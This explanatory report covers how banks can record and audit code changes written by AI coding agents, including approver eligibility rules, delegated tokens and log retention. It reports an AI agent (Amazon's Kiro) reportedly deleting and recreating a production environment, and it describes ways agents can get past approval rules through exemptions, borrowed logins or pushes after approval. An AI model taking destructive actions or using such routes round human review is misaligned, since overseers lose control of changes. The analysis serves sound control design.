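A bank could isolate the effect of naming the agent by adapting the experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026). Participants chose between two patches, both written by AI models, then chose again after being told who had supposedly written them. Because the code stayed the same, the researchers could attribute a change of mind to the label. In the bank's version, reviewers would look for planted defects, and only half of them would learn that an agent had written the code. As *Engineering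 Reliable Coding Agents* argues, the measure to watch is what reviewers do, not how many changes carry a label.

Outside researchers could test the link between controls and behaviour without planting anything. Farrag and Saber predict that projects' histories will record the least human involvement at events that the providers' terms don't mention and where no record shows a check, and the most at events where the documentation describes a control that forces a check. To test this, researchers would have to match agents' pull requests with each project's approval settings at the time and with the terms that governed the agent. The public studies of reviews have not done this.

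Deterrence will remain the hardest part to measure, because few employees attempt fraud and those who succeed don't report it. A firm could plant penny-skimming code in the changes Ben reviews and measure how often he notices it, which would replace the invented 12 per cent with a real figure. The firm still wouldn't know how high that figure must be to deter Asha.

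## What happens when a process has no place for the agent

A bank can record the agent, the requester and the approver correctly only if its systems have a place for all three names. Firms designed many of these systems only for employees. Suppose the bank's ticketing tool has a single "developer" field that accepts only names from the staff directory, its repository accepts only commits from the bank's own email addresses, and its managers review access rights from a list of employees. None of these has a place for the agent that wrote Asha's fee change.

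The bank can ban the agent, exempt it from the rules, let it work under Asha's login, or add it to the directory as if it were an employee. Each choice weakens a different control, and if two systems handle the agent differently, their records also contradict each other.

### Shutting the agent out

GitHub lets firms group their requirements for a repository into rulesets. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* explains that a ruleset can require signed commits or accept only email addresses that match a pattern. Copilot's agent could not sign commits at first, and GitHub automatically disabled it in any repository with a rule it could not meet.

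Blocking the agent keeps the rule intact, but developers who want the agent's code can find other ways to merge it. Microsoft's training page *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* told users whose repositories required signed commits to rewrite the commit history before merging. If Asha recommitted the fee change under her own name and signed it, the commit would satisfy the rule, and GitHub would put a "Verified" badge on code she had not written.

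Vercel, a web-hosting company, has an agent with the same problem. It reviews code and suggests fixes that an engineer can apply with one click. In *Add GPG signing support for Vercel Agent code review commits*, a post on Vercel's forum, a customer complained that applying a fix this way produced an unsigned commit. To comply with their signing rule, the customer's engineers had to copy the suggestions and commit them from their own machines, or squash the commits and overwrite the branch. The signatures still identified the engineer who made each commit, but when an engineer copied the code by hand, the commit didn't show that it came from the agent unless the engineer added a note.

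In November 2025, GitHub let administrators exempt Copilot from chosen rulesets while keeping the rules for people. Copilot began signing its commits in April 2026, which removed one reason for an exemption and made Microsoft's advice out of date. But Copilot still has no email address at the bank, so a rule on email addresses can still block its commits. The bank could add Copilot's address to the permitted pattern, which would be safer than an exemption because the rule would still apply to every commit.

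### Exemptions that outlast their reason

If the bank exempted Copilot from its signing rule in December 2025, the exemption has been unnecessary since April, but it causes no errors that would remind anyone to remove it. It may also cover more than the bank intended. GitHub applies exemptions to a whole ruleset, so if one ruleset requires both a signature and an approval, an agent exempted from signing is also exempted from approval. Copilot can't use this to bypass approval, because it can push only to its own branch and can't merge. An exempt agent from another vendor, with wider push rights, could push code to the protected branch without approval.

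GitHub has two kinds of exemption from its rules. Under "always allow", it checks the rules and prompts the account to bypass them, while under "exempt" it doesn't check them. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends "exempt" for trusted, high-volume automation and says that it "silently skips enforcement", whereas an ordinary bypass generates "prominent audit signals". An auditor would therefore find no bypass events from an exempt agent and would have to read the list of exemptions instead.

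GitLab introduced similar exceptions to its approval policies in release 18.2. To exempt a service account, a firm adds the account's ID number to the policy, and GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* lists no field for a reason or an end date. Unlike a person, a service account can use its exception without giving a reason. GitLab does log each bypass and keeps the policy in a file under version control, so an auditor can see that the account used its exception, as well as who added it to the policy and when.

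An exception can also outlast the software it was meant for. The bank may have exempted a service account in 2025 because a script used it to update version numbers. If somebody later connects a coding agent to that account, the agent inherits the exception, and the policy no longer requires approval for the agent's changes to the fee code. This risk follows from how the product works, but no published incident seems to involve a leftover exemption for a coding agent.

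Refusing all exemptions also has drawbacks. *Exceptions and bypass in MR approval policies*, a GitLab design proposal by sashi_kumar (2025), warns that firms whose policies block legitimate automation build workarounds or remove the policies. GitLab's *Make enforced [approval_settings] in MR approval rule policies configurable* describes a customer that deploys software by having a service account commit to its main branch, which its policy forbids. The customer removes the compliance framework behind the policy before each deployment and restores it afterwards. In between, the policy presumably doesn't restrict anyone working on that project. An exception for the service account alone would be narrower, as long as someone removed it once it was no longer needed.

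### An agent under an employee's login

When every system expects an employee, the easiest solution is to run the agent under Asha's account. GitHub and GitLab will still stop her from approving the pull request. But this weakens the access review, in which managers periodically confirm that each account has only the access its owner needs. Asha's manager may rightly confirm that she needs to be able to restart the fee system in an emergency, without knowing that an agent has the same access all day and may use it without asking Asha. If the agent restarts the system, the log will record the restart under Asha's name.

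An Amazon outage in December 2025 shows the danger, although the company disputes the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, was responsible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* repeats an anonymous source's claim that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a short extract from another news report, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but in this case it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than expected.

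Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. In both accounts, the permissions were too broad. If Briefly's extract is right, those permissions also explain why the two sign-offs didn't help. A bank would be in the same position if it required Ben to approve the agent's pull requests but let the agent, logged in as Asha, change production directly.

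Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a peer is anyone other than the author, Asha might qualify as the peer of her own agent.

### An agent in the staff directory

The bank could add "Coding Agent" to the directory so that the ticket's developer field accepts it. If the ticketing tool checks that the developer and the approver are different, Asha can then approve the fee change herself when Ben is on holiday. The ticket passes because the tool has no record that the agent was working for her. A GitHub bot account with no link to its requester creates the same gap.

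Segregation of duties has then failed, but every test of it still passes. An auditor might pick 25 tickets, compare the developer with the approver, and find two different names each time. A sample of 2,500 would give the same result, because the test compares the wrong pair of names. The access review would pass too. The agent needs to write code and Asha needs to approve code, so each has suitable access, and a review of one account at a time doesn't check whether one instructs the other.

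*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a costly version of this outside software development. A technology company used separate agents for sales, revenue accounting, purchasing and pay. Each had appropriate access to its own system, and every access review passed. But together the agents booked revenue, bought outside services and raised commissions on the same deals, and no person checked whether the deals made money. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit. Acciarri and Sullivan, who work for the accounting firm PwC, don't name the company, which may be an illustration rather than a real client.

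### Systems that contradict each other

Suppose the ticket for the fee change lists Asha as the developer while GitHub lists Copilot. If the bank runs a script that matches tickets to pull requests by developer name, the script will report an error for every change the agent writes. Staff will probably learn to ignore these errors, including the rare one caused by someone attaching unapproved code to an approved ticket.

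Even a single platform can treat the same agent inconsistently. GitLab's *Security policy bypass_settings ignored for service accounts when evaluating approval rules* is a bug report about a service account that was exempt from a security policy. When the account pushed code directly to a protected branch, GitLab allowed it, as intended. When the account opened a merge request, GitLab still required an approval and logged no bypass. The customer was using Renovate, a tool that updates a project's external dependencies, and its updates got stuck. A team in a hurry would have been tempted to let the account push directly, which would have left no merge request for anyone to review later.

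A merge queue, which tests approved pull requests in order and merges each one that passes, can cause a subtler mismatch. Cursor sells one, and Farrag and Saber found that it requires GitHub to let Cursor's app push to the protected branch or bypass the restrictions on merging. If a tool with those rights rewrites the commits, pushes them itself and then closes the pull request, GitHub may list the pull request as "closed" instead of "merged", even though "closed" normally means that nobody used the code.

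Auditors choose their sample from a list that should contain every change in the period. If a bank compiled that list from merged pull requests, it would leave out any change that reached production without one, and the auditor could never select it. The bank would do better to start from the commits in the protected branch and trace each one back to a pull request.

### Questions the fee ticket cannot answer

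The ticket for the fee change has fields for a description, one developer and one approver. The bank has to choose whose name goes in the developer field, and each choice makes some questions impossible to answer from the ticket.

| Auditor's question | Developer field names Asha | Developer field names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked the agent for the code? | Not recorded, because the ticket shows no agent | Not recorded |
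| Who or what wrote it? | Asha, which is wrong | The agent, but not which model or version |
| Did somebody other than the requester approve it? | Yes, if the approver is Ben | Unknown, even though the two names differ |
| What instructions did the agent receive? | Not recorded, and the auditor has no reason to ask | Not recorded |
| Which other changes did the agent write? | Unknown | A search of the tickets would find them |

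If the bank puts Asha's name in the field, it can still show that duties were separate, but it loses track of the agent's work. A search for her name returns the changes she wrote herself as well as the agent's, and misses those the agent wrote for her colleagues. If the bank puts the agent's name in the field, a search finds the agent's changes, but the tickets don't show whether the people who approved them had also requested them.

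The repository may contain the missing facts. GitHub, for example, says each Copilot commit has a permanent link to its session log. But an auditor who sees "Asha" in the ticket's developer field may not think to check the repository, because the ticket appears complete.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Several outages hit Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. According to the company, none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

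Amazon's internal documents, as journalists describe them, are harder to interpret. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that one document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference was deleted before the meeting the document was for. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, which would require engineers to have two people review each change and to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. An outage on 5 March, which reportedly led to the loss of 6.3 million orders, followed a production change deployed without formal documentation and approval. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the same report, also lists bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes.

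Amazon's denial and the reported reset can both be accurate, because a rule for critical systems covers every engineer who changes them, not just "engineers working with AI tools".

The two kinds of rule also need different records. A firm can't enforce a special sign-off for AI-assisted changes unless it knows which ones they are. A ticket with one developer field can't show this, and even a perfect record of authorship would not have covered the wiki incident, where the AI gave advice and a person acted on it. A rule based on which system is being changed needs only a list of systems. If the bank required two human approvals for changes to anything that calculates fees, the rule would apply to Asha's change regardless of the name in the developer field.

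No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a firm because its change records left out an AI agent, or because the person who requested an agent's work also approved it. No published audit finding seems to be based on either failure. The closest public findings, such as the Florida Auditor General's on the state's accounting system, concern ordinary gaps in authorisation, testing and review.

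The lack of public cases is weak evidence that firms are managing well. Most audits of internal controls stay private, and a regulator that found such a case could describe it simply as poor change management. The failures also tend to be hard to detect, because an auditor can't report an agent that appears in no record and won't question an approval when the ticket shows two different names.

### How far older bots are a precedent

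This problem is arguably not new, because firms have run scripts and bots under service accounts for decades and already have procedures for them. Each account has an owner, limited permissions and a place in the inventory. GitHub's terms of service also allow machine accounts. Farrag and Saber report that a person sets up the account and accepts the terms for it, and that its owner remains ultimately responsible for what it does.

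Bots have also worked in code repositories for years without obvious harm. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Wessel and colleagues in which 26 per cent of 351 popular GitHub projects used bots, and those projects' measurements did not change consistently after they adopted them. They also cite a study by Alfadel and colleagues in which developers accepted 65 per cent of the security updates that Dependabot proposed across 2,904 projects.

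The comparison holds for access, because an agent needs its own credentials, narrow permissions and a named owner for the same reasons a script does. Amazon's argument about Kiro is sound to that extent, since an overly broad role is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, similarly told TechTarget that nobody, "AI or not", should have that much access to production without peer review.

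Listing one owner per agent in the inventory fails for segregation of duties, because a bot's owner and its requester are usually the same person or team, while an agent's often are not. If a script updates version numbers every night, its owner decided what it would do, so its inventory entry identifies the person behind all its changes. But forty developers might give the bank's coding agent different instructions on the same day. The inventory would list one owner for all of that work, perhaps a manager who had seen none of the requests. The bank can't tell whether Asha may approve the fee change unless it knows who asked for it.

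Treating an agent like a script also doesn't work for testing. An auditor can rely on an earlier test of a script because the script works the same way until somebody changes it. Acciarri and Sullivan point out that agents can behave differently between runs when their inputs or context change, so they recommend continuous monitoring instead of periodic tests. A bank that tested its agent on web page corrections in January would learn little about how it handles refunds in June.

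An agent that runs every night on a fixed prompt falls in between. The service-account procedure can cover it reasonably well if the inventory names the person who created the prompt and if other people's tickets and comments can't redirect the agent.

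## A change record that names both the agent and the approver

The bank could fix the fee ticket by replacing its single developer field with separate fields for the requester, the agent and the approver. The bank would then not have to decide whether Asha or the agent is the author. An auditor who counts prompting as writing could check that Asha did not approve the change, and one who thinks the agent is the author could find its name in the same record.

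### The smallest useful record

Nine fields are enough for every view that requires an independent human. One is the commit hash, an identifier that Git calculates from a commit's contents. The table shows where a bank that uses GitHub and its Copilot agent could find each field.

| Field | Where it is today | What the bank has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Requester, or owner of the automation | Co-author line in each commit; audit log | A copy that outlasts the log |
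| Agent and its version | Git author and signature, which name the agent | The version of the model and of any standing instructions |
| Session reference | Link in each commit | Nothing, for Copilot's cloud sessions |
| Commit hash | Git | The new hash, if merging creates a new commit |
| Approver | Pull request | A match with the staff directory, to show that the account belongs to a person |
| Revision approved | Pull request, which links each review to a commit | A copy of the hash |
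| Policy in force | Current settings; recent changes in the audit log | A copy of the rules at the time of the merge |
| Deployer | Deployment tool | A person's name, if a service account releases the code |
| Times | Every system | A single time zone |

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a `user` field that identifies the person who initiated an agent's action. This is better evidence of the requester than a co-author line, because the agent doesn't write it. The same page lists no field for the model's version in the session records that GitHub can send to a customer's own systems, so the bank would have to extract the version from the text of the request, if it appears there, or record it separately.

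For an agent from another vendor, the requester is usually the hardest field to fill. If Asha asks for the change in Slack and a bot opens the pull request, the bank has to copy her name from the Slack thread.

A script could assemble the record when the change merges and attach it to the ticket. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers so a firm can trace an agent's transaction across several systems. In this record, the ticket number links the ticket to the pull request, and the commit hash links the pull request to the build and the release.

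The completed record for the fee change might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Fee change, ticket FEE-318 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Asha | 7 July 2026, 09:12 |
| Agent and its version | Copilot cloud agent, model release of 22 June | 09:12 |
| Session reference | Link to the session log | 09:12 to 11:20 |
| Commit hash | `a41c9e2`, corrected in `d07b5f8`, merged as `e93d160` | 09:31, 11:20, 11:52 |
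| Approver | Ben | 11:46 |
| Revision approved | `d07b5f8` | 11:46 |
| Policy in force | Fee-code rules, version 14: one eligible approval, all tests passed | 11:52 |
| Deployer | Chen | 8 July 2026, 06:30 |

There are three hashes because the agent's first attempt rounded refunds wrongly and the bank used a squash merge. Ben pointed out the error in an ordinary comment, and Asha told the agent to fix it. After Ben approved the fixed version, `d07b5f8`, the squash merge produced a new commit, `e93d160`. An auditor can still check that this commit contains what Ben approved by comparing the hashes Git calculates for the complete set of files in each commit. Those hashes will match if Copilot's branch was up to date when the change merged. If it wasn't, the auditor has to compare the edits Ben approved with the edits that were merged.

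### Who may approve

The record lets the bank test every approval against one rule: the approver must be a person and must not be the requester, a contributor to the change or the owner of the automation that triggered it. As a formula:

eligible approvers = P − (R ∪ C ∪ O)

P is the set of people the bank allows to approve changes. R is everyone who asked the agent for any part of the final revision, C is everyone who wrote part of it, and O is whoever owns the automation. The formula removes everyone in R, C or O from P. It applies to people, not accounts, so Asha can't become eligible by logging in under a second account.

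| Case | Requester | Contributors | Automation's owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben approves | Asha | Agent | None | Ben's approval counts |
| Asha approves | Asha | Agent | None | Asha's approval does not count |
| Asha edits the agent's code and Ben approves | Asha | Agent and Asha | None | Ben's approval counts if it covers her edits |
| A scheduled agent runs with no prompter | None | Agent | Asha | Ben's approval counts; Asha's would not |

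Even if somebody else had requested the agent's code and Asha had only edited it, she would be ineligible to approve it because she had contributed to it. Ben would also have been ineligible if he had fixed the refund code himself or told Copilot to fix it. He stayed eligible by leaving the instruction to Asha, so she decided what to ask for and he judged the result.

The scheduled case gets harder when people change jobs. If Asha moves to another department and Ben takes over her nightly automation, Ben becomes its owner and can't approve its work. Asha no longer owns it, but the agent still follows her prompt. The bank should therefore count the author of the current prompt as a contributor. Until Ben rewrites the prompt, a third person has to approve the work. If a colleague's comment starts an automation, that colleague is a requester too.

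Neither platform enforces the whole rule. GitHub does not count the requester's approval of work by its own agent, but it does count it for other vendors' bots. GitLab lets the owner of a scheduled automation approve its work. Farrag and Saber also list an optional GitHub setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to push code. It would stop Ben from approving if he had pushed the last commit, but not if he had pushed a correction and the agent had then pushed another commit.

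The bank can close these gaps with an automatic check that must pass before a merge. The check would compare the approver with the names in the record, and it should fail if an agent wrote the change and the record shows neither a requester nor an owner. No developer or agent should be able to alter the check alone.

This rule is stricter than the card industry's standard, which might accept Asha as the reviewer. It could still be too lenient for an EU bank that reads "functions" in Article 17 as departments. Such a bank would also have to remove the requester's department from P.

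### Tokens that name two parties

The platform can record both Asha and the agent only if it receives both identities when the agent acts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to provide them. It is part of OAuth, a family of standards that give a program limited access to an account without the account's password.

Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. If the agent impersonates Asha, the platform can't distinguish it from her, and running the agent under her login has the same effect. When she delegates to it instead, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her. GitLab's composite identity is a form of delegation.

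To get a delegated token, the agent sends the bank's login server one token that represents Asha and another that represents itself. The server checks both and, if the bank's policy allows, issues a new token. Its main contents would be:

```json
{
  "sub": "asha",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the person whose authority the agent is using. The `act` (actor) claim identifies the software using that authority. If the coding agent hands the tests to a second agent, the server can put the second agent in `act` and nest the coding agent inside that claim. The platform may consider only Asha and the second agent when it decides whether to allow a request, because earlier actors are included for information.

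A token like this could solve GitHub's problem with other vendors' bots. If the token behind a bot's pull request named Asha as its subject, GitHub could read her name and discount her approval, as it does for Copilot's pull requests.

Engineers are still working out how to apply the standard to AI agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose practices based on existing standards in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The July version of their draft, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, the identifier of a registered program. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) objects to inferring the actor from `client_id`, because several agents can share one registration. If the bank registered its writing and reviewing agents together, both would have the same `client_id`, and an auditor could not tell which had acted.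 McGuinness instead uses `act` to identify the actor and recommends a label that can mark it as an AI agent.

None of these drafts is a finished standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September 2026 with its own version. McGuinness's was an individual proposal with an expiry date of 1 November. A third, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have asked users to consent to a particular agent by name, but it has expired. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. Krishnan works at JPMorgan Chase, so at least one large bank employs someone working on the problem. For now, a bank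 buying an agent should insist that its logs name both the agent and the approver, and worry less about the format.

Tokens also expire, so they can't serve as the lasting record. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's cloud agents can obtain five-minute identity tokens that identify the agent's run. Those tokens accompany the agent's requests to other systems but add nothing to the commit. The platform has to record the names when it receives them.

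The IETF draft sets minimum contents for an audit entry, including the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision to allow or refuse it, the time and an identifier that connects related entries. The list does not include an approver, because the draft is about what an agent may access. The draft also states that a user's confirmation in the agent's own window is not enough authorisation by itself. If Asha clicks "continue" when the agent asks whether to go ahead, the bank should not record that as an approval of the code.

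### Connecting the approval to the code

A signed commit protects the names and the code together, but it can't contain Ben's approval, because he reads the commit only after it's created. His approval has to refer to the commit by its hash.

This matters when somebody adds code after an approval. GitHub has an option that dismisses earlier approvals when new commits arrive, which Farrag and Saber infer is off by default. Without it, Ben could approve `a41c9e2` and the bank could merge `d07b5f8` on that approval. The danger is greater with auto-merge, which merges a pull request as soon as it has the required approvals and its tests pass. GitHub turns auto-merge off if somebody without write access pushes new code, but not if somebody with write access does. An agent with write access to the branch could therefore push a change after Ben approves, and GitHub could merge it without anyone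 reading it. A bank that allows auto-merge should also turn on the option that dismisses earlier approvals.

Attestations can record all of this in a form that is hard to alter. Under SLSA, they cover who made each change, when, and which technical controls the platform enforced. The record of enforced controls would fill in the policy field automatically, so nobody would have to search through the settings later.

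A firm can also add its own properties to a second, summary attestation if their names begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. The bank could define `ORG_SOURCE_INTERNAL_INDEPENDENT_APPROVAL`, document that it means a change passed the eligibility rule, and have the platform add it only when the check succeeds. This would also work around an inconsistency in SLSA, which requires two people at Level 4 but whose list of permitted values for the level achieved stops at Level 3.

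Under SLSA, a control must also operate continuously. If an administrator switched the approval rule off for a weekend, the bank could claim the control again only for revisions made after the rule was back on. An auditor could see that gap, which a sample of 25 tickets might miss. But SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its detailed attestations, so a bank that uses both GitHub and GitLab may need two programs to read them.

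### From control to auditor's test

The table connects the main requirements to the record and suggests a test for each.

| Control | Evidence | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| DORA Article 17 | Requester, contributors, approver, revision approved | Apply the eligibility rule to every change |
| DORA Articles 20 and 21 | The agent's own account, requester | Pick actions by agent accounts and trace each to a person |
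| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Approver, plus management's approval of the release | Check that the reviewer was not the author and that the manager was neither |
| PCI DSS 6.5 | Ticket, test results, deployer | Match each release to an approved change, and check that developers can't release code alone |
| PCAOB AS 2201 | Policy in force at each merge | Check that the rule was on all year, and examine every bypass |
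| SOC 2 CC8.1 | The firm's description of its control, and the record | Check that the description covers requesters, then repeat the control |
| NIST AC-5 and AU-10 | Requester, agent, session reference | Check which duties the firm separates, and connect the agent's session to a person |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Signature with name, time and meaning | Confirm that the signature belongs to one verified individual |
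| SLSA Level 4 | Attestation, and two people's reviews | Confirm that both people reviewed the final revision |
| COSO's guidance on prompts | Version history of each automation's prompt | Compare the prompt that ran with the approved one |

The record in the example needs one more name to meet SLSA Level 4, because an agent uploaded the code and only Ben reviewed it. Asha could add hers by reviewing the code too.

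The record is machine-readable, so an auditor can run the eligibility rule on a whole year's changes. This is more likely than a sample to catch a rare failure, but it requires a complete list of the commits in the protected branch. The auditor could also ask Asha to request a harmless change and try to approve it herself, to see whether the check stops her.

Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a harder test, in which the auditor picks one of an agent's transactions at random and asks the firm to reconstruct it from start to finish in every system involved. For the fee change, the bank would pass if it could start from `e93d160` and produce Asha's request, the agent's session, Ben's approval and Chen's release.

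### Twelve months of audit, six months of log

An annual audit covers twelve months, but GitHub keeps much of the evidence for less time than that.

| Record | How long GitHub keeps or shows it |
|---|---|
| Commits, pull requests and merges | No stated expiry |
| Audit log entries for reviews and changes to settings | 180 days |
| Test runs that are still waiting for someone to approve them | 30 days |
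| Audit log entries for Git events, such as pushes | 7 days |
| Copilot session data available through GitHub's programming interface | 48 hours |
| List of agent sessions on the administrators' page | 24 hours |

Suppose the auditor of the bank's 2026 accounts starts work on 15 January 2027. The log then reaches back only to 19 July 2026, so the entries for the first 199 days of the year are gone, including Ben's approval of 7 July, which dropped out of the log on about 3 January. An auditor who didn't specify a date range would see even less, because the log shows only the past three months by default, according to GitHub's *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account*.

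The pull request still shows that Ben approved the change, but the history of the settings is gone. The auditor can no longer tell from the log whether the required-approvals rule was on in March, or whether somebody switched it off for an afternoon.

The bank can solve this by sending the log to storage it controls. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* explains that customers can keep the exported data for as long as they need. The stream covers only events after the bank turns it on, so a bank that starts in October should also copy the older entries that GitHub still has.

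A stream can fail before anyone at the bank notices. GitHub checks each stream every 24 hours and emails the enterprise's owners if it is misconfigured. They then have six days to fix it before they risk losing entries. If the bank pauses a stream, GitHub holds up to a week of data, but after three weeks it holds none. GitHub may also send the same event twice, so the bank should remove duplicates before counting approvals.

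A bank that runs GitHub on its own servers sets how long audit log data is kept. GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* warns that data older than the set period is permanently deleted. Twelve months would be too short, because an auditor who arrived in mid-January to review the previous year would find its first two weeks missing. Fifteen or eighteen months would leave time to finish the audit.

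Since July, the bank has also been able to export developers' sessions with agents. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that some enterprise customers can stream prompts, responses and the agent's use of tools. The stream includes sessions in code editors and on the command line, so the bank would have a copy even if Asha deleted a session from her machine. It covers only Copilot, so a bank that also uses Claude Code would need a separate arrangement.

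### Privacy, storage and delay

Keeping every prompt is intrusive. Developers may paste in customers' details or complain about a colleague, and a manager could use the logs to judge how hard someone works. GitHub's *Monitoring agentic activity in your enterprise* describes a setting that records the developer's Copilot account, computer login and machine name without collecting prompts or responses. All collection through that system is off by default, and GitHub advises firms to turn on only what they need.

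The eligibility rule needs only names, because it depends on who asked for a change, not on what they asked for. Names alone would not help an investigator who suspected that Asha had requested penny-skimming code. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends logs that allow a firm to audit prompts and the system's reasoning "where possible". A sensible compromise is to keep full session logs for the fee code and other sensitive systems, let only auditors and investigators open those logs, and record only names elsewhere.

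The change records need little storage, but the sessions need more. If agents made 20,000 changes a year and each record took up 2 kilobytes, the records would total 40 megabytes. GitHub cuts off each streamed prompt or response at 1 megabyte, so with 50 prompts and 50 responses per change, the sessions would take up at most 2 terabytes, and most would be far smaller than the limit allows. The limit matters more to an investigator, because a long response may be incomplete, although GitHub marks the ones it has cut.

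Delay is harder to avoid. When approvals lapse, Ben has to review the change again after every correction, however small. Asha can reduce these repeat reviews by finishing her own checks before she asks him to review. The bank can also run the eligibility check when a pull request opens, so that she finds out at 09:31, rather than at the end of the day, that the only available colleague is ineligible.

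### When there is no second reviewer

Suppose Asha leaves the bank for a small payments company where she is the only developer. She requests every change and owns every automation, so under the eligibility rule nobody can approve any of the changes.

Her new employer needs compensating controls, which are other measures that achieve the same purpose. AS 2201 and the card industry's standard both allow them, but neither lists substitutes that will always pass. The company should therefore agree its arrangements with its auditor before the year begins. These are the main candidates.

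| Substitute | What it can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A developer from outside the company approves changes to the fee code | Stop errors and fraud before release | Cost and delay |
| A manager, and not Asha, releases each version | Stop a release that has no ticket | The manager may not understand the code |
| Somebody outside development compares every change in production with the tickets each month | Find changes that nobody authorised | The harm may already have happened |
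| The finance team recalculates a sample of fees | Find skimming and rounding errors | Faults in anything it doesn't recalculate |

Only the outside developer satisfies the eligibility rule, and the company could limit the cost by using one only for code that affects money. The monthly comparison and the recalculation find problems after they have happened. If the company handled a million payments a month and Asha's code took half a penny from each, she could collect £5,000 before anyone checked. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on the size of the company, but the owners can estimate it.

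The recalculation is probably the most useful of the four for the effort it takes, because nobody has to read code. A colleague with a spreadsheet can work out that the fee on a £12.30 payment should be 18 pence. The colleague should work from the ticket, not from Asha's prompt, and choose the payments without telling her which ones.

These substitutes work only if Asha can't alter the evidence. A sole developer often has full control of the repository and can switch off its rules and delete its logs. The company could instead give that control to a manager and stream the logs to an account that Asha can't open. It could also aim for SLSA's Level 2 or 3, neither of which requires a second reviewer. SLSA describes Level 2 as suitable for organisations of any size.

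A second AI agent could also review the code, but its approval would not satisfy the eligibility rule. The outside developer is the safest choice for a company that must comply with Article 17.
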